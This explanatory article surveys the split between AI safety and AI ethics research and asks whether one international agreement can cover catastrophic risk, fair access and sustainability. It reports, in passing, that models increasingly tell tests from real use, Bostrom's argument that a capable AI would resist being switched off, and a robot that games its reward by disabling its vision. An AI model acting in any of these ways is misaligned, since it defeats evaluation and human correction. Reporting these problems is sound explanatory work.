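# AI safety, AI ethics and global AI governance: can one agreement cover catastrophic risk, fair access and sustainability?

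## The two communities and the three aims

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research and advocacy aimed at limiting the harm artificial intelligence (AI) causes. People in AI safety work mainly on large-scale harm from increasingly capable systems, which might escape human control or help someone make a weapon. People in AI ethics work mainly on fairness, accountability, labour, rights and power in the AI that companies and governments build and use now. Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s. People in both want governments to restrain AI companies, but they disagree on what the main problem is, what counts as evidence for it and who should decide what to do.

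Governments differ in a similar way. Some enter international talks worried mostly about catastrophe. Others worry about missing out on the technology, or about the electricity and water that data centres use. It is an open question whether one international agreement can reduce catastrophic risk, give countries fair access to AI and limit its environmental harm. These aims do not divide neatly into catastrophic risk for safety researchers and the other two for ethics researchers.

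### A health adviser built abroad

Suppose the health ministry of a low-income country puts an AI adviser into its rural clinics. A foreign company built the adviser on its own large language model. Patients text questions to it, and nurses consult it about diagnoses and doses.

Similar services already exist. In Kenya, the organisation Jacaranda Health runs a text service for pregnant women that now receives 15,000 questions a day, Durrie Bouscaren reported in NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). In South Africa, a tuberculosis programme that uses AI to help read chest X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people by December 2024, according to figures Rennie Naidoo cites in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026).

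A safety researcher would probably start with the model the adviser is built on. A model with enough knowledge of microbiology to advise on infections may also have enough to help someone grow a pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The researcher would want to know whether such safeguards still work after the company adapts the model for clinics.

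Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A clean result in the ministry's trial might therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave in the clinic. The company will also presumably swap in stronger models as it builds them. A nurse who can overrule the chatbot is a reasonable safeguard while it only gives advice, but she may be a poor one if its successor orders drugs and schedules staff by itself.

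An ethics researcher would start with the patients. She would ask how often the adviser gets things wrong in the capital's language and in a minority language, and whether the errors fall more heavily on women or children. Whitehead (2026), in *‘AI Is Not There to Replace a Physician’*, reported an expert's case for building African health AI around local problems and on local data, and an imported adviser may well not be built that way. The researcher would also ask whether patients agreed to send their symptoms to a foreign company, and whether they could refuse and still see a nurse. If the adviser wrongly tells a woman to stay at home, someone has to answer for it, and she needs a way to complain. People in the field call this recourse. Finally, the researcher would ask who makes money from the arrangement and whether any of it stays in the country.

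The two researchers would also trust different evidence. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers from across both fields and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of human subjects less, while interviews and participatory research are more established in AI ethics. In medicine, the choice of evidence can change the conclusion. Naomi Calder, in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026), described a study at Kenya's Penda Health clinics that found fewer documented errors with AI support. A later trial of a system called AI Consult 2.0 found no significant change in treatment failure after 14 days. That does not prove the system useless, but a ministry that looked only at error counts would have been too confident in it.

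When an AI system gives a wrong drug dose in a minority language, a safety researcher sees a reliability failure and an ethics researcher sees an injustice, but both would find the error in the same log.

### What each community puts first

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers treat alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. When a system goes wrong, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for the institutions and old inequalities that the system reproduces.

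The published work gives a more detailed picture. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They found several concerns almost only in the ethics papers:

- people's lack of recourse against automated decisions
- data collection without consent
- algorithmic management of workers
- unequal effects of AI on climate and environment

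The safety papers were almost alone in dealing with catastrophic risk, agents that improve themselves, collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Both fields worry about systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance, but they often approach these problems differently. On governance, for example, ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is liable, while safety researchers want to ensure that the system is technically reliable.

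The two communities also have different institutions. Ethics researchers have two main conferences, both dating from 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Typical ethics organisations are the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Safety researchers work in the large AI companies, in nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, and in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) runs a conference that draws people from both communities.

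### The vocabulary of the three aims

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting global disruption. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people in AI ethics also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Two delegates could therefore endorse a sentence about "existential risk" and mean different things by it.

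Much of the concern about catastrophe focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Newer models soon overtake these systems, so negotiators who write rules for "frontier AI" have to decide whether the rules still cover older models.

The equity agenda is the demand that countries, and groups within them, share AI's benefits, burdens and decision-making fairly. This demand is especially strong in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries, many of which negotiate at the United Nations as the Group of 77 and China. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

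Access is the part of this agenda that a treaty could most easily quantify. It means a country or group's practical ability to use, adapt and build AI, which requires models, data, skills and compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems). The health ministry in the example has only limited access, because its clinics can use the adviser but nobody in the country can alter it, and the company can raise the price or withdraw it. An open-weight model would change that, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own machines. The ministry would still need the machines and the engineers. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, which normally also requires the developer to release code, training data and documentation under terms that allow reuse.

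Sustainability means keeping AI's emissions and its use of energy, water and materials within acceptable limits. This aim also crosses borders in the example, because the data centre that runs the adviser may be in a third country, whose residents share their electricity grid and water with it.

Neither research community covers all three aims. Environmental impact appears mostly in the ethics literature. Bristow and colleagues argue that fair global access to advanced AI does not fit neatly on either agenda and gets too little public debate. Most of the strongest advocates of fair access are governments. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, argued that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and called fair access to compute and data essential. That edition narrowed its scope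 to frontier risks and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered.

They left such matters partly to a new United Nations body, whose members took the opposite approach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven domains, including security, the economy, the environment and human rights. The panel's co-chairs stressed different dangers when the report was released, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist, warned that on the present course humanity will fail to realise the gains AI promises. Scientists can evidently assess all three aims in one document, but governments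 would find it much harder to accept duties on all three.

### Communities, not parties

The AI safety and AI ethics communities have no formal membership. Bristow and colleagues describe the popular stereotypes of each in order to challenge them. In these stereotypes, the safety researcher cares only about extinction, sees the problem as technical and believes the excitement about AI, while the ethics researcher cares only about present social harm, sees the problem as social and thinks the excitement is hype.

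Real people combine these views more freely. They disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. A person's view on one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their views on the others. Someone may fear uncontrollable AI and also distrust every company that claims to be preventing it. Security professionals, open-source developers, investors and people in poorer countries have their own priorities, and some people on both the political left and right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. In Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), the ethicist Wendell Wallach had earlier sorted the worries into three groups: justice, existential danger, and the handing of decisions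 to machines, as in self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The third group could belong to either field.

The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" do not help distinguish the two communities. A false facial-recognition match that leads to an arrest is a safety problem in any ordinary sense, and concern for people not yet born is an ethical position.

The differences are still real, as Bristow and colleagues acknowledge. One source they identify is a disagreement over a forecast. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. Another source is a moral disagreement. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to those who are worst off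 now. Evidence could narrow the disagreement over the forecast, but it is less clear what would narrow the moral one. Although opinions vary, researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together.

### Three questions that people run together

Debates about AI governance often confuse three questions: whether the two communities can cooperate, whether the three aims are compatible, and whether one legal text can cover them all. For example, people may treat a friendly joint workshop as proof that a treaty is within reach, or a bitter online exchange as proof that it is not.

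The two communities can cooperate without agreeing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, bridging worldviews and bridging problems. They argue only for bridging problems, partly because merging the communities might lose a useful diversity of approaches. In the health example, two researchers who will never agree on the odds of extinction could still design one audit of the adviser together.

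Goodwill between the two communities does not settle whether the aims are compatible. The ministry might want an open-weight version so that its own engineers can correct errors in local languages. But anyone who downloads the weights can also try to remove the safeguards against misuse, so even colleagues on excellent terms would still have to decide whether to release them.

Even if they agreed on a compromise, such as running a copy of the model inside the country under joint supervision, putting it into international law would raise new problems. The company's home government might refuse to sign, and health, export controls and emissions already fall under different ministries and treaties. Yet governments sometimes combine aims that their experts keep separate, because each government gets something it wants in return for a concession. Negotiators call this issue linkage, and it can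 work even between parties that have different worldviews and don't much like one another.

### Treaties, declarations and resolutions

The word "agreement" covers instruments with very different legal force. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states under public international law, whatever its title, so a convention, covenant or protocol can be a treaty. Governments usually sign the text and then ratify it, which means they formally consent to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. States that do not join a treaty have no duties under it.

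States that join a treaty can sometimes opt out of parts of it. A state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision for that state. Negotiators may also place some duties in an optional protocol, which states join separately. If a treaty offered access to technology in return for safety duties, its drafters would have to forbid reservations that exclude those duties. Otherwise, a government could take the access without accepting the duties.

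A political declaration sets out principles. States do not ratify it, and it is generally not legally binding, though it may carry political or moral force. Governments issued one at Bletchley Park in 2023. Because signing a declaration commits them to little, governments can list safety, access and sustainability together without deciding what happens when they conflict. A declaration that names all three is therefore weak evidence that a treaty could do the same.

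A United Nations resolution is a formal decision by one of the organisation's bodies. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, and resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations to governments. But the Assembly can also create and fund institutions, as it did in August 2025 when it set up the scientific panel on AI. The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every member state, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the companies that build frontier AI.

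## How the two fields formed, and the first proposals to join them, 2014 to 2021

AI safety began with arguments about hypothetical machines, while AI ethics began with studies of products that companies were already selling. Those origins still shape how people in the two fields reason about harm. By 2016 they were criticising each other in print, and a few researchers soon proposed ways for them to work together.

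### Superintelligence and a cleaning robot

The fear of uncontrollable machines is much older than either field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. When early forecasts of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow tasks, and some avoided the larger subject to protect their reputations. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) attributes the subject's return to the success of deep learning, which made bold forecasts more plausible, and to a burst of publicity that began mainly with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

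Bostrom argued that machines could come to exceed people at nearly every mental task. High intelligence would not by itself give such a machine humane goals, because a very capable system can pursue almost any aim. Almost any aim also gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it can achieve little once it is off. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine built to make paperclips, which turns everything within reach into paperclips. If such a machine could overpower its makers, they might get no chance to correct their mistake, so they would need to know how to control it before they built it.

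Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the subject into something that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. They did not start from superintelligence. In their view extreme scenarios tended to produce speculative and imprecise discussion, so they wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers do not intend. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

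- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell a lost phone from litter, although people can only occasionally check its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
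- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list every other object it might damage. If the designer penalises any change to the room, the robot will also try to prevent changes that other people make. A better approach is to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

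Roytburg and Miller connect this agenda to the older arguments, for example by relating side effects to Bostrom's paperclips and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. The same research could therefore interest both people who feared extinction and people who feared faulty products. The imported health adviser would face distributional shift from the start if its makers had trained it mostly on patients elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues also declared strong support for work on privacy and fairness, so they did not start out hostile to AI ethics. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies.

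Effective altruism gave AI safety a moral case and much of its early money. Members of this movement try to work out where their donations and careers will do the most good, and many concluded that preventing human extinction was among the best uses of them. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which had close ties to the movement, made risks from advanced AI a priority. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote its stated preference, other things being equal, for developments that would affect more people more deeply. A funder who applies that test will tend to favour extreme risks over local ones. The field's priorities therefore partly reflect the moral views of a small number of donors, though this doesn't make the research wrong.

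### Audits of courts and cameras

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Julia Angwin and three colleagues compared the scores of several thousand people in one Florida county with their criminal records over the next two years. Among defendants with no new offence on record, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

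The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true. Researchers soon proved that when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, no imperfect score can satisfy both standards of fairness. Choosing between the standards is a question of justice that better engineering cannot settle.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known early study in AI ethics. Joy Buolamwini started the work in 2016 as a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after her own struggles with face-detection systems, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The study first examined two standard collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A product could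 score well on such a test and still fail many darker-skinned people.

They therefore built their own test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types. The researchers then ran the photographs through three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

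| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall figures did not show which groups the errors affected most. MIT News reported that two of the products were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time for women with the darkest of the six skin types, which is close to guessing. Poor photographs did not fully explain the gap. When Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African pictures, which had consistent lighting and poses, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

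The researchers mostly acknowledged the study's limits. Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from identifying a suspect, and they called for further work to see whether similar gaps appeared elsewhere. They also thought face shape or gender presentation, as well as skin colour, might explain some of the errors. But they had shown that outsiders could test how well a company's product worked for different groups without the company's help, and others could copy the method.

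Buolamwini and Gebru published their paper in the proceedings of the first FAccT conference, which gave computer scientists a place to publish alongside the lawyers and social scientists who had already been studying automated decisions. American civil-rights law already recognised "disparate impact", the principle that a rule can be discriminatory if it burdens one group more than others, even unintentionally. Legal scholars had asked whether people should have a right to due process when computers score them. The paper's "intersectional" analysis, which looks at darker-skinned women and not just at women or at darker-skinned people, takes its name from a term used by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw.

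Roytburg and Miller trace other roots to science and technology studies and to critical theory. Scholars of science and technology studies examine how social choices enter technical work, while scholars of critical theory examine how institutions keep some groups in power over others. The AIES conference drew on a similar mix of disciplines and included some of the early work on reconciling the two fields.

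### Two ways of reasoning about harm

Safety researchers often compare dangers by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the expected loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive today:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, so the figure of eighty million deaths is an average over the possible outcomes. It is useful for comparing risks. By this measure, a 1% risk of extinction is worse than a disaster certain to kill ten million people. A funder would also want to know how far a project could lower the risk. Cutting it from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and few charities could promise as much.

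Many safety researchers give future generations the same weight as people alive now. Baum points out that those generations could contain far more people, so even a tiny probability of extinction seems to outweigh most other problems. He describes people who hold this view as thinking that any "nonzero probability" of an AI takeover deserves attention, but one can assign a nonzero probability to any number of imaginary disasters. Baum also notes that people who accept the reasoning still have to weigh AI against nuclear war and global warming. Not all safety researchers rely on tiny probabilities, however. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten can argue for precautions in much the same way as people argue for fire safety rules.

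Critics object that nobody agrees on how to estimate the probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but there are no past cases of superintelligent machines to draw on. The expected loss in the example falls to 8,000 deaths if the chance is one in a million and rises to 800 million if it is 10%, so the answer depends almost entirely on the number that people know least about. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

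Researchers disagree even on what would count as evidence. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give the example of failures in current systems. One person sees them as small-scale examples of what a more powerful system might do, while another considers that an unwarranted extrapolation. Sætra (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, expected disagreement over probabilities and impacts to continue.

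Safety researchers can answer that people who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as though its probability were close to zero. This seems right, and it is a good reason to take some precautions, but it does not justify believing 1% in particular, or ranking spending programmes by a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

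A separate objection, which better forecasts would not answer, is that the calculation leaves out who suffers the harm and who causes it. Two policies might have the same expected number of deaths even if one spreads the danger over everybody and the other puts it on a poor region that gets none of the benefit. The total is also the same whether people die in an unforeseeable accident or because a company ignored its own engineers. Counting only deaths also leaves out the defendant who spends an extra year in prison. Baum points out the irony that opposition to racial bias and the argument for setting it aside in favour of the far future both rest on the equal worth of every person.

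An analyst can fix part of this by giving extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who believes the worst off should have priority is likely to work on AI and social justice whatever they think of the forecasts. Responsibility is much harder to include in the sum. Most people think that a company owes something to a person it has wronged, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

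Researchers in AI ethics usually start with an injustice they can document. They measure which groups bear it, then trace it back to the data, business decisions and institutions that produced it. In the COMPAS case, that means asking why courts bought the program, what its designers counted as success, and whether arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Finally, they ask who has the power to change things and what that person or organisation owes to those affected. Other people can check this kind of evidence, and researchers can usually identify someone to hold responsible.

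This method is slow to detect harms without precedent. If an AI system helped someone design a new pathogen, there would be no complaints to study until people fell ill. Nor can researchers interview people about losing control of a machine that does not exist yet. Waiting for documented cases works well for harms that start small and recur, but badly for harms that are enormous the first time they occur. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers also complain that calls for justice or inclusion can be too general to show what to change in a model.

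Ethics researchers also look ahead, using how institutions treated people before to predict how they will use a new tool. Present harms can also build on one another. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality. This forecast of lasting, very large-scale harm starts from documented injustice. It works because the future harm resembles the present one, so the same approach would help less with a danger that resembles nothing on record.

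### From two camps to four dimensions

In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in *The New York Times* that warnings about superintelligence had drawn millions of dollars and were distracting from discrimination by existing systems. That charge became central to the later public quarrel. A few months afterwards Baum (2016) replied, in effect, that some actions would reduce both kinds of danger, so nobody had to choose between them.

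Baum's 2018 paper develops the idea. It calls the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and proposes a different dividing line. On one side would be "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and on the other "intellectualists", who pursue it for its scientific interest. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be allies, with three joint projects:

- making it normal for AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work
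- doing technical research that makes any AI system safer, such as the work on the cleaning robot's problems
- building up expertise and institutions in government that will still be useful when the technology changes

Baum recommended that campaigners often stress present-day issues, because researchers and politicians find them easier to accept. People who came to care about AI's effects on society this way might still care when today's distant problems become immediate, and some might come to care about future generations as well. The tactic is sensible, but an ethics researcher could fairly object that it treats discrimination partly as a way of recruiting people to another cause. Baum's dividing line also leaves open the hardest question, which is which effects of AI matter most. People who want AI to benefit society can still want opposite things, and Baum accepted that they would go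 on arguing about this.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it is a mistake to see near- and long-term issues as disconnected, and that each camp could benefit from the other's work. In their view, people concerned with the long term should care about the present because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could strongly affect what happens later. People concerned with the present could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. This argument is easy to accept because it doesn't require anyone to change priorities, but for the same reason it gives little help to a funder who can afford only one project.

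Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the words "near-term" and "long-term" were causing some of the trouble, because people used them for four separate things, each a matter of degree. These were capabilities (whether a researcher studies today's AI or something much more advanced), impacts (how far into the future the effects reach), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be).

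Separating capabilities from impacts brings out questions that neither camp was likely to ask, such as how present technology can have very long-term effects. An ordinary scoring algorithm could deepen inequality in ways that later generations cannot undo, and emissions from the data centres now in use can also have lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this neglected area.

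Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the vocabulary led people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had argued against Bostrom's warning by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

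Their analysis left one conflict unresolved. The most extreme harms are often the least certain, so a researcher who wants to work on problems that are both well understood and enormous will have few to choose from. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this tension was a central cause of the divide. Clearer language settles some disputes by showing people what they disagree about, but it probably will not settle whether to prioritize the more certain harms or the more extreme ones.

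### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas turned to legal theory for a way to act while such disputes continued. They found the incompletely theorized agreement, in which parties agree on a concrete measure but not on the reasons for it. The idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who presented it in the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) and the article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995).

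Sunstein wanted to explain how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. Judges have many cases and little time, and they must keep working with colleagues whose philosophies they reject. They therefore agree on who wins a case and on a narrow explanation, without trying to settle the deeper theory. Similarly, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think nature has rights, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

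Sunstein distinguished this from a looser kind of agreement, in which people endorse a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators may all vote for "reasonable" regulation, for example, and leave others to decide what that means. Sunstein thought such agreements could be useful and had made some constitutions possible. Most international declarations on AI are of this looser kind.

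Stix and Maas set two conditions for using the narrower kind in AI policy. The underlying disagreement must be relatively intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there is too little time to reason it through. The parties must also urgently need to deal with a shared practical problem. Stix and Maas thought AI met both conditions, but acknowledged that others might dispute the urgency.

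Stix and Maas supported their case with three historical examples. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers argued publicly over their field's future and may have lost a chance to shape policy as a result. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three hand-picked cases cannot show that unity generally works, and Stix and Maas conceded that some circumstances differed. But the cases do make it plausible that politicians listen less to experts who seem to be rival interest groups.

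Stix and Maas suggested restricting AI tools that monitor people and steer their opinions or behaviour without their knowledge. Ethics researchers could support this because companies and governments already use data to manipulate people who have no means of objecting. Safety researchers could support it because a future government might use much stronger tools to make its own values permanent. Both groups could support the same rule on transparency and accountability without accepting each other's forecasts. Stix and Maas also saw opportunities for agreement on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

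Stix and Maas acknowledged the drawbacks. A careless agreement may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" instead of a certification scheme with named tests. They called this the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their differences and still get no usable policy. Even a precise agreement may come too early, when the two groups might have found a better policy if they had kept talking. The method is also less secure in AI policy than in court, because judges have to reach a decision, while researchers and governments can walk away.

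Such agreements may also break when circumstances change. Suppose both communities support limits on releasing a powerful language model. The ethics researchers want to prevent fraud against vulnerable people, and the safety researchers want to establish a habit of caution before more dangerous models arrive. If someone invents a reliable defence against the fraud, the ethics researchers may then prefer full release, so that outsiders can examine the model for bias, while the safety researchers still want the limits. Because the two groups had set their reasons aside, each may not have known why the other supported the limits. They could reduce the surprise by recording their reasons alongside the policy and setting a date to review it, though they might still disagree.

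## The public quarrel of 2020 to 2023 and the distraction argument

While Stix, Maas and others looked for policies that both communities could support, the communities were moving apart. They quarrelled first over how big language models should get, and then over the distraction argument, the charge that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. The argument rests on claims about public opinion, money and politics, so people can check at least some of it.

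### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had written *Gender Shades* with Joy Buolamwini, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues, including Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", wrote a paper criticising the race to build ever larger language models, a technology Google's business relied on. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December Google ended her employment immediately, saying it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said it had fired her. Two months later Google also dismissed Mitchell.

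Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. They wanted researchers to consider the environmental impact first. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Researchers at Google later recalculated the 284-tonne figure as about 3 tonnes. The paper also asked whether the people most harmed by climate change would benefit from these models. The Maldives may be under water by 2100 and floods had hit 800,000 people in Sudan, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Developers were also collecting more text than anyone could document, and that text overrepresented younger people and richer countries.

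Bender and colleagues asked developers to weigh these costs before building a model, to collect only as much data as they could document, and to look for research directions other than making models larger. So AI ethics already had a single argument that covered sustainability and fair access, but not catastrophic risk. Their view that such models do not understand language is less convincing now, since later models did mathematics and programming that few people in 2021 expected of them. But the questions about cost and data don't depend on that view.

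The affair probably made many ethics researchers slower to trust what AI companies said about their own responsibility. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which takes no direction from the industry.

### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. They wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect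 products already on sale or AI research in general.

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within days, writing in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that talk of "powerful digital minds" attributes companies' choices to machines. They traced such talk to longtermism, the belief that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They were concerned about worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters also noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

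The two groups wanted more of the same things than their tone suggested.

| Subject | Signatories of the pause letter | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, so that people always know when they are looking at it |
| Harm from products | Legal liability | Builders accountable for what their systems produce |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits, certification, tracking of large stocks of compute | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model design |
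| Workers | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Larger models | A pause of at least six months | Regulation, so that profit does not set the course |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not them, nor academics who depend on their money, but also the people most affected |

Gebru and colleagues acknowledged some of this overlap. They overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because its signatories had raised propaganda, job losses and liability. The letter did leave out the low-paid workers who filter disturbing output and the artists whose work AI companies had used.

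Even the pause, which no leading laboratory adopted, was close to what Bender and Gebru had urged two years earlier, when they asked whether models were getting too big. It seems both sides could have reached an incompletely theorized agreement, supporting the same limit on size for different reasons. But the letter's drafters emphasized their own reasons, asking whether humanity should build minds that might replace it, so anyone who signed would appear to endorse those reasons too.

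### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. A text this short could attract people who agreed on little else. Because it committed them to no policy, it is an agreement of the looser kind that Sunstein described, in which people accept a principle without agreeing on what it requires.

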